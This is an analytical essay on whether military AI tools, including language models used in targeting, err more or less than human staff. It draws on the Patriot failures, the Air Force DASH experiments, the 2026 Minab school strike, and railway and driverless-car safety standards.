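Older military software has failed, and people have died as a result. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defense battery was there to stop it but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), explains why.

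The Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer stored the first 24 bits and cut off the rest, which put each tick off by about a ten-millionth of a second. After the battery had run for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. At a Scud's speed, this shifted the area that the radar searched by 687 meters, and the system found no missile there. Israel had warned of the drift two weeks before the attack, and engineers had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

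In 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. On March 23 a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and killed both of its crew, and on April 2 another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that crews had too little awareness of what else was in the sky, and that the Army had trained them to trust a largely automatic system. The board wanted operators to have more control.

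Whether that error rate is high depends on the denominator. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles in that war, so the two aircraft were two of eleven targets. They were also a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of coalition flights. Anyone who compares a model with the Patriot has to use the same measure for both.

GAO reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One test team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In 2016 GAO found a military command system still using eight-inch floppy disks, which the Air Force has since replaced. These findings show that the Defense Department has tolerated weak software, but old computers aren't necessarily unreliable, and GAO's figures on their age don't measure how often they make errors.

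These cases support one part of the comparative-risk reply, which is that officially approved systems fail, some for elementary reasons. But engineers traced the Dhahran failure to a specific arithmetic error and corrected it, which nobody can yet do for most language model errors. The 2003 shootdowns also count against hasty automation, because the crews trusted the machine as they were trained to.

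### The Air Force's head-to-head experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-known direct comparison between military staff and AI tools, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. At an unclassified site in Las Vegas, software companies and an in-house team build tools in a short time, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with the work of military crews.

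In the second experiment, DASH 2, staff and AI tools planned which aircraft and weapons to use against given targets. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a general told reporters in September 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The AI tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked. One used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

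The Air Force's own account was more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" after two weeks of development. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. If 70% of those solutions were valid, users would get about 90 bad options per problem.

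DASH 3, in the fall of 2025, used harder problems and produced the strongest result yet for the comparative-risk reply. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the official results:

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
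| Human time | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Machine time | About eight seconds for ten plans | Under one minute |
| Human plans that were viable | No figure published | 48% |
| Machine plans that were viable | "On par" with humans; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, also said that his staff had seen no hallucinations. The Air Force has not identified which tools used language models, although his remarks suggest that some did.

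He acknowledged several limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and people forgot or misremembered much of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of that data beforehand so its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

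Comparing 97% with 48% sets the best of seven teams against typical human performance. The Air Force gave no viability figures for the other tools or for the best human crew, so outsiders cannot compare best with best or average with average. The Air Force also did not fully retest the mistake about clouds, because staff added weather by hand as airfield closures and delays.

A defender of the tools could reasonably answer that war also puts tired people in front of unfamiliar problems, especially a large war with China, which would be new to nearly everyone in it. The 48% is therefore relevant to such a conflict, but it isn't the baseline for ordinary planning by an experienced staff. At a minimum, DASH 3 refutes any claim that AI can't match trained people at military planning tasks.

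Later experiments have added little evidence about accuracy. DefenseScoop reported on a larger follow-up in May 2026, but the early results were about how quickly decisions were made. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes both a crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel and the software that displayed measurements during each trial, but does not report what share of the plans were viable.

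### People who use a model

The Pentagon mostly plans for people to work with models, so the relevant comparison is usually between a person alone and a person with a model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI.

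Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision, and better when it was to create something, such as a text. They also did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

The first finding supports the comparative-risk reply. The others make it harder to rely on the promise that a human will stay in charge. If a tool really is right 97% of the time and a stressed planner 48%, the planner's corrections may do more harm than good, even though the planner is supposed to be the safeguard. Most of these experiments used older and narrower AI than today's language models, so the size of the effects may have changed.

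One cause of such losses is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, but the results suggest that brief training, such as the hour's course Michael described for users of GenAI.mil, could move people from too little trust in AI to too much.

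Two newer studies found similar effects with language models, though neither involved military analysts. Defense One describes a January 2026 Wharton study in which users spent less and less time scrutinizing a model's answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". In February, a Princeton team found that a popular chatbot's default way of responding made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

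Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that commanders face a paradox: a more reliable system can be more dangerous because people stop watching it. Suppose a model gets one answer in 10 wrong and its user catches nine out of 10 errors. One answer in 100 is then an uncaught error. If the model improves to one wrong answer in 50 but its user relaxes and catches only half the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is still one in 100. Testing the model alone would show a fivefold drop in errors, but the people who depend on its answers would be no safer.

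There are hints of this in military use. One DASH 3 participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, arrived skeptical and came to trust the tools more, although she described some outputs as "about 80% solutions". The Air Force has not reported how often crews caught the other 20%, so it is unclear whether her new trust was justified. In combat the pace is much higher. Manson told GZERO Media that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Across the whole system, that is one target every 17 seconds instead of one every 86. She thinks this is eroding the ability to cross-check.

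### Tasks with no baseline

Some tasks are easy to score. Experts can check whether an image shows a tank, and a qualified linguist can compare a model's translation of an intercepted call with a junior translator's. Pfaff separates such puzzles, which have right answers, from mysteries, such as what an enemy intends. Plans are hard to judge by their results, because the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned one may succeed. The "viable" plans in DASH 3 passed a review, but no one carried them out against a real enemy. The Canadian forecasts show that analysts can score some predictions about intentions if they state them precisely and keep records for years.

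Language models in Maven seem to be used mostly for tasks that fall between these two kinds. Manson told Bateman that they speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find targets in imagery. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published an error rate for those steps, with or without a model. Manson complained that the public lacks concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where commanders have chosen not to use one. A single disaster, such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, can reveal a weakness in the process but isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

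The clearest case of fewer mistakes comes from the geospatial agency's maritime safety office, which used software to sort 1,100 messages a day and recorded 35% fewer data entry errors than with earlier manual methods, according to Whitworth. The factual premise of the comparative-risk reply holds for clerical work of this kind. It also holds for a first look at footage that would otherwise go unwatched, if people check the output. One strong but limited result supports it for fast planning. The latest public figures on vehicle recognition go against it.

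Neither officials nor critics can cite a measured comparison for the targeting work that worries critics most, so neither can know whether a language model makes more or fewer mistakes than the staff it assists. Only the military has access to the records of both the model and the staff, and it could also run some exercises without the model to see what the staff do on their own.

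## Was the 2026 Minab school strike a human failure or an AI failure?

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike in the southern Iranian town of Minab hit a target that turned out to be the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike. Officials have described, mostly anonymously, how staff and software handled the target.

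The published death tolls differ. Iranian state media put the toll at at least 175, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March, while Just Security counts at least 165 children, teachers and parents. In a late November Newsweek article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site. According to an Associated Press reconstruction carried by 95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), neither the number of munitions nor a full list of the dead was available in July.

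The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran on March 7 without offering evidence. Fragments from the site looked like parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran doesn't have, and a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

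### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the building and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances were opened. The walls were painted blue and pink. Commercial satellite images showed all of these changes, and the school had had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to the commands, still listed the building as part of the base. Just Security reports that Central Command officers used that label to produce target coordinates without checking it against current images.

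One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The note therefore never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office criticized long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

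### From blaming AI to blaming people, and partly back

AI was an obvious possible cause of the strike because the campaign had relied on it so heavily. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cooper called the assault twice the scale of the "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Maven supported nearly all of some 13,500 US strikes, according to Reuters figures cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

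In mid-March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different explanation. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance from a list Central Command has built over decades. The military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones. Albergotti concluded that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

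Much of this was inference from how targeting usually works. Albergotti's sources described what reviewers would normally have done with such a target, and could not say whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. His article is good evidence that the false label came from people, but weaker evidence about what happened in the last days before the strike, when both people and software handled the target.

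In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the investigation at length, but it appeared in a partisan newsletter and its title goes further than the findings. The officials named flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, also lists old data, old images and Maven among Bloomberg's findings.

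Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

Albergotti and Bloomberg can both be right, because the false label and the failure to catch it can have different causes. Officers who ignored a warning also have a reason to blame software, and a software company has a reason to blame the data.

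None of this shows that a language model chose the school. Models such as Claude scan and summarize documents in Maven, according to Albergotti. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but NDTV attributes a similar number of options to Maven as a whole, and neither connects Claude to the school. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the targets.

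### Why "human or AI" is a poor division

The military had several safeguards that could have kept the school off the final list. The accounts from The Decoder, Albergotti, Erfan and Just Security together suggest how each one failed or may have failed:

| Safeguard | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Analysts watch listed sites for changes | One saw the change in 2019, but the note stayed in an unconnected tool |
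| Staff keep the target database current | They reviewed the building several times and left the entry as it was |
| Specialists vet the intelligence behind a target | This step is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Civilian harm staff review the site | Nobody did |
| Military lawyers confirm that the target is lawful | A review based on the old label could not have revealed the error |
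| Reviewers recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Without newer images to compare, they had little reason to doubt the label |
| Computer vision compares old and new images | This normally follows only if a reviewer notices something odd |
| Maven flags stale records | Some staff expected this, but no flag appeared |

Several of these safeguards depended on the same database entry. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. A lawyer, a targeting officer and a computer program that all start from the same wrong label are not independent checks, and a fourth check of the same kind would add very little. A check that used a different source, such as a current photograph, a map website or the 2019 note, could have helped.

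Reviewers also had to notice a problem before the image-comparison software would be used to check for one, while some staff expected Maven to flag problems for them. Just Security warned that if Maven had taken in the agency's old labels unchecked, it might have "laundered" the mistake by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. The error would still have been human, but harder to see.

An example with invented numbers shows how a missing flag can mislead. Suppose one target record in 100 is out of date, and the software flags nine in 10 of those. About one in 1,000 unflagged records is then out of date. If the software does not check for old records at all, one in 100 unflagged records is out of date. The person at the screen sees no flag in either case. In a list of 1,000 unflagged targets, staff who wrongly believed the software was checking would expect about one outdated record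 when there were about 10.

It is not publicly known whether anyone had required Maven to find stale records. Palantir's statement and its addition of such a function after the strike both suggest that nobody had. In that case, some staff were relying on a safeguard that nobody had specified or tested. Khlaaf and Myers West object to this kind of gap. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

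### What the case does for the comparative-risk reply

The Minab strike strongly supports one part of the reply, that the existing process makes terrible mistakes. Staff had about seven years to act on the analyst's discovery, most of them without wartime pressure, and did not. The United States had made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. A critic who treats human review as a safe default has to explain both cases.

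The case gives less support to the claim that a model would have done better. Albergotti is probably right that software could have found the school, given how much public evidence there was. But the software Central Command used did not flag the error, and the fact that another tool might have caught it is little evidence of how well the one in service works. A useful checker must also avoid flagging so many valid targets that reviewers begin to ignore it. Nobody has published how often Maven catches such errors or wrongly flags valid targets, before or after the changes. And if CNN's sources are right that commanders ignored warnings they already had, another warning might not have stopped the strike.

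The Minab strike also shows that the human baseline for judging an AI tool can change. On orders from Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan. If the department compares an AI tool with the staff who remain after such cuts, the tool may look good mainly because the alternative has become worse. A fairer test would also include a properly staffed team working at a slower pace.

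Haste is harder to defend here than in Emil Michael's example of a missile that arrives in 90 seconds. The school was a fixed building, and the United States chose when to begin the attack. The order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, which left staff much less time to finalize targets than in past conflicts. Although there may have been good military reasons for surprise and for hitting so much at once, planners could have struck the most urgent targets first and held back fixed sites with old records until someone had looked at a new image. Nothing public suggests that waiting a day or two to strike this site would have put the United States at a disadvantage.

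Blame is a separate matter from the choice of tools. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Just Security argues that the Defense Intelligence Agency shared this duty with Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander who approved the strike. None of them could pass it to Maven. For an engineer deciding what to fix, though, the useful comparison is between the staff's whole process without Maven, with Maven as it was in February, and with the later version.

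### What changed, and what is still secret

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has stricter rules for refreshing old targets, The Yeshiva World reports, drawing on Bloomberg. These changes support the view that AI can make targeting safer, since a machine that compares every target with recent images would provide the kind of independent check that was missing. But a person still has to correct the authoritative database, which the 2019 warning never reached. Staff also now have more reason to trust a target that Maven doesn't flag, which makes it more important to measure how often Maven misses a problem.

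The Pentagon's investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to The Jerusalem Post. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the findings were still secret in late November. Until they are released, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven ranked or recommended the building, whether it had access to the 2019 note, or what its users had learned about its limits. Outsiders also don't know what the ignored warnings said or whether the warnings concerned Minab in particular. Nor do they know whether a language model summarized the file on the site and, if so, whether the summary included the age of the intelligence.

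The number of similar mistakes is unknown too. As of early July, military leaders had not ordered the full intelligence assessment that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. Central Command had also restricted access to the investigators' interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used them. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Minab became known because so many children died there. If an old record led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the mistake may never have come to light. Without a systematic review of the other strikes, even the Pentagon cannot say how often that happened.

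## When do safety engineers accept "no worse than what we have now"?

Even if the Pentagon counted its mistaken strikes, somebody would still have to decide whether a model that caused no more of them was good enough. Engineers who work on trains, chemical plants and driverless cars face a similar decision whenever a new system replaces an old one. They sometimes accept "no worse than what we have now", but they limit which old systems a designer may compare against and what the comparison may leave out.

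### Rules from railways and industry

The best-known rule is a French one that railway engineers call GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". French regulations now use a close variant, GAME, "globally at least equivalent". Both require a new or modified transport system to be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. STRMTG, the French state's technical agency for ski lifts and guided transport, has published two guides to applying GAME. *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) covers urban rail and secondary railways, and *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) covers driverless shuttles and trucks.

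The word "globally" lets designers make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another, or with a stricter operating rule, if they can justify the trade. But they may not count the lives saved when travelers switch from cars to the new service. A military equivalent of counting those lives would be to excuse a targeting model's errors on the grounds that AI will shorten the war.

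Comparison is also only the second choice, because designers must first follow any regulation or recognized technical standard that applies. If there is none, they may compare the new system with an existing one. If no existing system qualifies, as often happens with inventions, they have to analyze every hazard in detail. To qualify, the older system must have run for at least two years with a good record, be of the same type, do a comparable job and operate in comparable conditions. Designers have to list every difference between the two systems, show that none of them lowers safety, and allow for advances in engineering since the older system was designed. An approved outside body reviews their choice.

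The European Union (2013) sets similar conditions for railways in Regulation 402/2013. The older system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must be one that regulators would still approve today. The company proposing the change then signs a declaration that it has controlled every identified hazard to an acceptable level.

A language model that takes over work from intelligence analysts would probably not qualify for comparison under these rules, because software and a team of people are not systems of the same type. Its developers would have to do the detailed hazard analysis, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want. The French legal text leaves some room for argument, since it compares levels of safety and not the systems themselves.

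Another European principle, minimum endogenous mortality, takes no account of the old system. Engineers start from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged about 5 to 15, which they put at roughly two in 10,000 per year. A new technology must not add noticeably to that rate, and the customary limit is a twentieth of it, or one death per 100,000 people per year. Starr similarly set his design target for nuclear power at a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. The advantage is that the limit stays the same however dangerous the old system was. The principle is hard to apply to weapons, which are meant to kill some of the people exposed to them, but it could apply to accidents at a base in peacetime.

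British regulators rely on a third principle, that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Some are unacceptable, and some are small enough to be broadly acceptable. Those in between are tolerable only if whoever is responsible for them has reduced them until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Engineers call such a cost "grossly disproportionate". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses this test for advanced AI.

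ALARP also requires comparison, but with every practicable option, not only the system in use. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, engineers must judge all the options against the same baseline, and HSE will not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. A model could therefore make half as many mistakes as the analysts and still fail if its owner had left out an affordable safeguard that would halve them again. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) extends this reasoning to machine learning and also treats too much caution as harmful, because it can keep useful technology out of service.

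### Comparison with human drivers

Driverless cars are a closer parallel to military AI, because software takes over a job that people do now. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that authorities should license automated vehicles only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm" compared with human driving. The car industry calls this a positive risk balance. Its literal meaning is stricter than "no worse", although many people in the field treat the two as the same.

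The result depends on which human drivers regulators use for comparison. The average driver's record includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or speeding. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions the stricter option of comparing the software only with unimpaired drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and sets the standard at "careful and competent human drivers". For intelligence work, the equivalent would be a trained and rested analyst with enough time, rather than the analyst at the end of a 16-hour shift whom Cameron Stanley described to Congress.

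Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known case for accepting a modest improvement in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the vehicles were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modeled.

As a simplified example, suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer could take over a quarter of all driving. Using them would save 1,000 lives a year. If a government waited ten years for much safer ones, 10,000 people would die whom the imperfect cars would have saved. The cars might also improve more slowly during the wait, because developers learn from experience on the road.

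This is a strong argument, and it carries over to war. A commander who refuses an imperfect tool is responsible for what happens without it. But Kalra and Groves assume a car that is 10% safer than human drivers. If regulators wrongly believe this and the car is 10% more dangerous, the same calculation gives 1,000 extra deaths a year. A 10% margin is also easy to misjudge. In Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a car that drives mainly on safer roads could have a far lower death rate than human drivers without driving more safely.

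Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has gone to some trouble to avoid that mistake. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares them with police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same cities, and adjusts for the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The results are:

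| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes the identification numbers of its federally required crash reports so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method on the first 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier study based on insurance claims also found large reductions, so the finding does not depend on police records alone.

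Waymo admits that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. Its human benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the choice of place matters a lot. Still, most plausible errors in the benchmark are too small to explain an 82% advantage. The comparison shows that people can measure a human baseline for a complicated task and that software can beat it by a wide margin, but no military has published a similar comparison for a language model.

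### What a good average can hide

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick for military AI. They point out that Starr and other founders of risk analysis didn't compare technology with human error, because people could not do the work of a nuclear reactor. They argue that safety concerns the harm a system causes while operating, not how well it does its job. If a model summarized 99% of reports correctly, for example, a safety assessment would examine what happens after it gets the other 1% wrong.

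The distinction is important, but researchers can still compare systems by the harm they cause, as Waymo does by counting injuries rather than successful trips. An analyst's mistakes cause harm too, so researchers could compare that harm with the harm from a model's mistakes. Khlaaf and Myers West also endorse ALARP, which engineers can't apply without comparing the available options.

Waymo's data partly support their other argument, that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. But the cars still had 48% fewer of these collisions than human drivers would have had, and the share is larger because other kinds of crash fell even more. Different failures are therefore not always worse, but they are a problem if existing safeguards depend on the old kind,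 as when a supervisor knows which mistakes a tired analyst tends to make but doesn't know this about a model.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, take a more moderate position. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept that an automated car should be at least as safe as a human driver, but deny that this is enough, because a lower total risk can hide several problems.

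The first is what they call a risk subsidy. A new car with automatic emergency braking and a computer driver might crash less than the average car on the road, but only because of the brakes. It would be safer still with a person at the wheel, so the benefit of the brakes hides the risk added by the computer driver. They cite a study in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it switched on than with it off. The same thing could easily happen in a military headquarters. Before Maven, analysts turned between eight disconnected screens. If a new system puts everything on one screen and adds a language model, staff may do better because of the screen. Only a test of the new screen without the model would show how much the model helped or hurt.

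Total harm can also fall while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a case in which total road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double, which they expect many people to find unacceptable. To use invented numbers, total deaths might fall from 1,000 a year to 500 while pedestrian deaths rise from 200 to 400. Banning the cars would then save 200 pedestrians a year, but 700 more people inside vehicles would die, so a ban is not obviously the better policy. The sensible response would be to make the cars better at avoiding pedestrians.

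The objection is stronger in war. A faster targeting process mainly protects the forces that use it, while its mistakes mostly harm civilians who get no benefit and had no say. The law of war also protects civilians in ways that it doesn't protect soldiers, so a commander can't simply subtract civilian losses from soldiers' gains.

Koopman and Widen's third concern is negligence. They argue that a computer driver should meet the same standard of care as a person in each case, whatever its average safety record. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Courts can use this principle to judge a death after it happens, but it is less useful for choosing between two systems that will both cause some deaths.

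Waymo's record includes a real case of this kind. Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the 2025–26 school year, and the company issued a recall in December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On January 12 it happened again in Austin. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a remote human assistant in Michigan had answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car didn't crash, so the incident doesn't affect the injury figures.

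Six vehicles passed that bus, including a passenger vehicle right behind the Waymo. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make the same kinds of mistakes as automated cars. But bad drivers make their mistakes separately, while the cars in a fleet run the same software and can all make the same mistake. In 2023 an overloaded phone network near a concert left a line of robotaxis stuck in San Francisco. Shared software also means that one good repair corrects every car, although the January incident shows that a first repair may not be enough. Shared faults are more dangerous when there is an enemy, because an opposing army would have good reason to look for a phrase or an image that fools every copy of a military model, whereas nobody on the road is looking for one that fools every Waymo.

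On balance, Koopman and Widen have the stronger argument. Khlaaf and Myers West refuse all comparison with people, which ignores the harm that people cause in the meantime. But a comparison needs more than an average, and officials who defend military AI have not yet offered even an average.

### Seven conditions for a fair comparison

The rules and objections above suggest that "no worse than what we have now" is a good reason to use a model if it meets seven conditions:

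1. The model and the people or software it would replace do the same task in the same conditions, as the French and European transport rules require.
2. Somebody has measured how well the present system performs, as Waymo has for human drivers.
3. The comparison includes the best available alternative, such as a properly staffed team or the old software with a cheap repair.
4. It covers how severe the errors are and who suffers from them, as well as how many there are.
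5. The model's failures are independent enough that one fault does not cause errors everywhere at once, or defeat the checks that should catch them.
6. People have a realistic chance to notice an error and recover from it. Car engineers already rate hazards partly by "controllability", the driver's ability to prevent the harm.
7. A named person accepts the remaining risk and answers for it, as US military standards and European railway law both demand in some form.

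The first two are essential, because without them there is nothing to compare. The fifth and sixth are matters of degree. If many units share one model, or a mistake would be irreversible, a reasonable authority would require the new system to be much safer than the current one, rather than just "no worse".

### A model that summarizes intelligence for a targeting cell

Consider a cell that reviews proposed targets, each with a file of perhaps 40 reports, images and intercepts. Currently, an analyst reads the file and writes a one-page summary, which an officer uses to decide whether the target goes forward. The proposal is to have a language model write the summary instead.

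The task has to be more precise than "summarize the file". The summary must keep any fact that could change the officer's decision, such as the age of the newest image, a sign that civilians use the building, or a disagreement between sources, and it must add nothing that is not in the file. To measure the baseline, evaluators could take several hundred old files, agree on the decisive facts in each, and have analysts and the model summarize the files without access to the list of those facts. Choosing the number of files and allowing for errors that occur together are separate statistical problems.

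The test must use the files as they arrive, with bad translations and missing dates. Its results apply only to the version of the model that the evaluators tested. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the same point about cars, where a single software update can undo a good safety record. This limit is a serious difficulty for a department whose secretary wants new models in use within 30 days.

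Suppose the results were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 summaries | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a decisive fact | 40 | 20 |
| Leave out a fact about civilians | 10 | 15 |
| Leave out a fact about civilians, and nobody notices before the strike | 5 | 10 |

The model is twice as good as the analysts on the measure in the first row, but twice as dangerous on the measure in the last. The last row could differ because an analyst who has read the whole file can answer the officer's questions about it, while nobody in the cell has read the file that the model summarized. If the model's speed also let the cell handle five times as many files a day, there would be ten times as many uncaught omissions about civilians each day. Real results might be much better for the model. But with results like these, a vendor who reported only the first row would mislead the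 buyer even though the report was accurate.

There are probably better alternatives than today's analyst working alone. Ordinary software could print the date of the newest image at the top of every summary, at almost no cost. The cell could also keep the analyst as the author and have the model search the file for anything the analyst missed. That version would probably do better on most of the seven conditions, because the model's omissions would matter only where the analyst had made the same ones. Under ALARP, the cell would have to adopt such measures if they were practicable, even if the model already outperformed the analysts without them.

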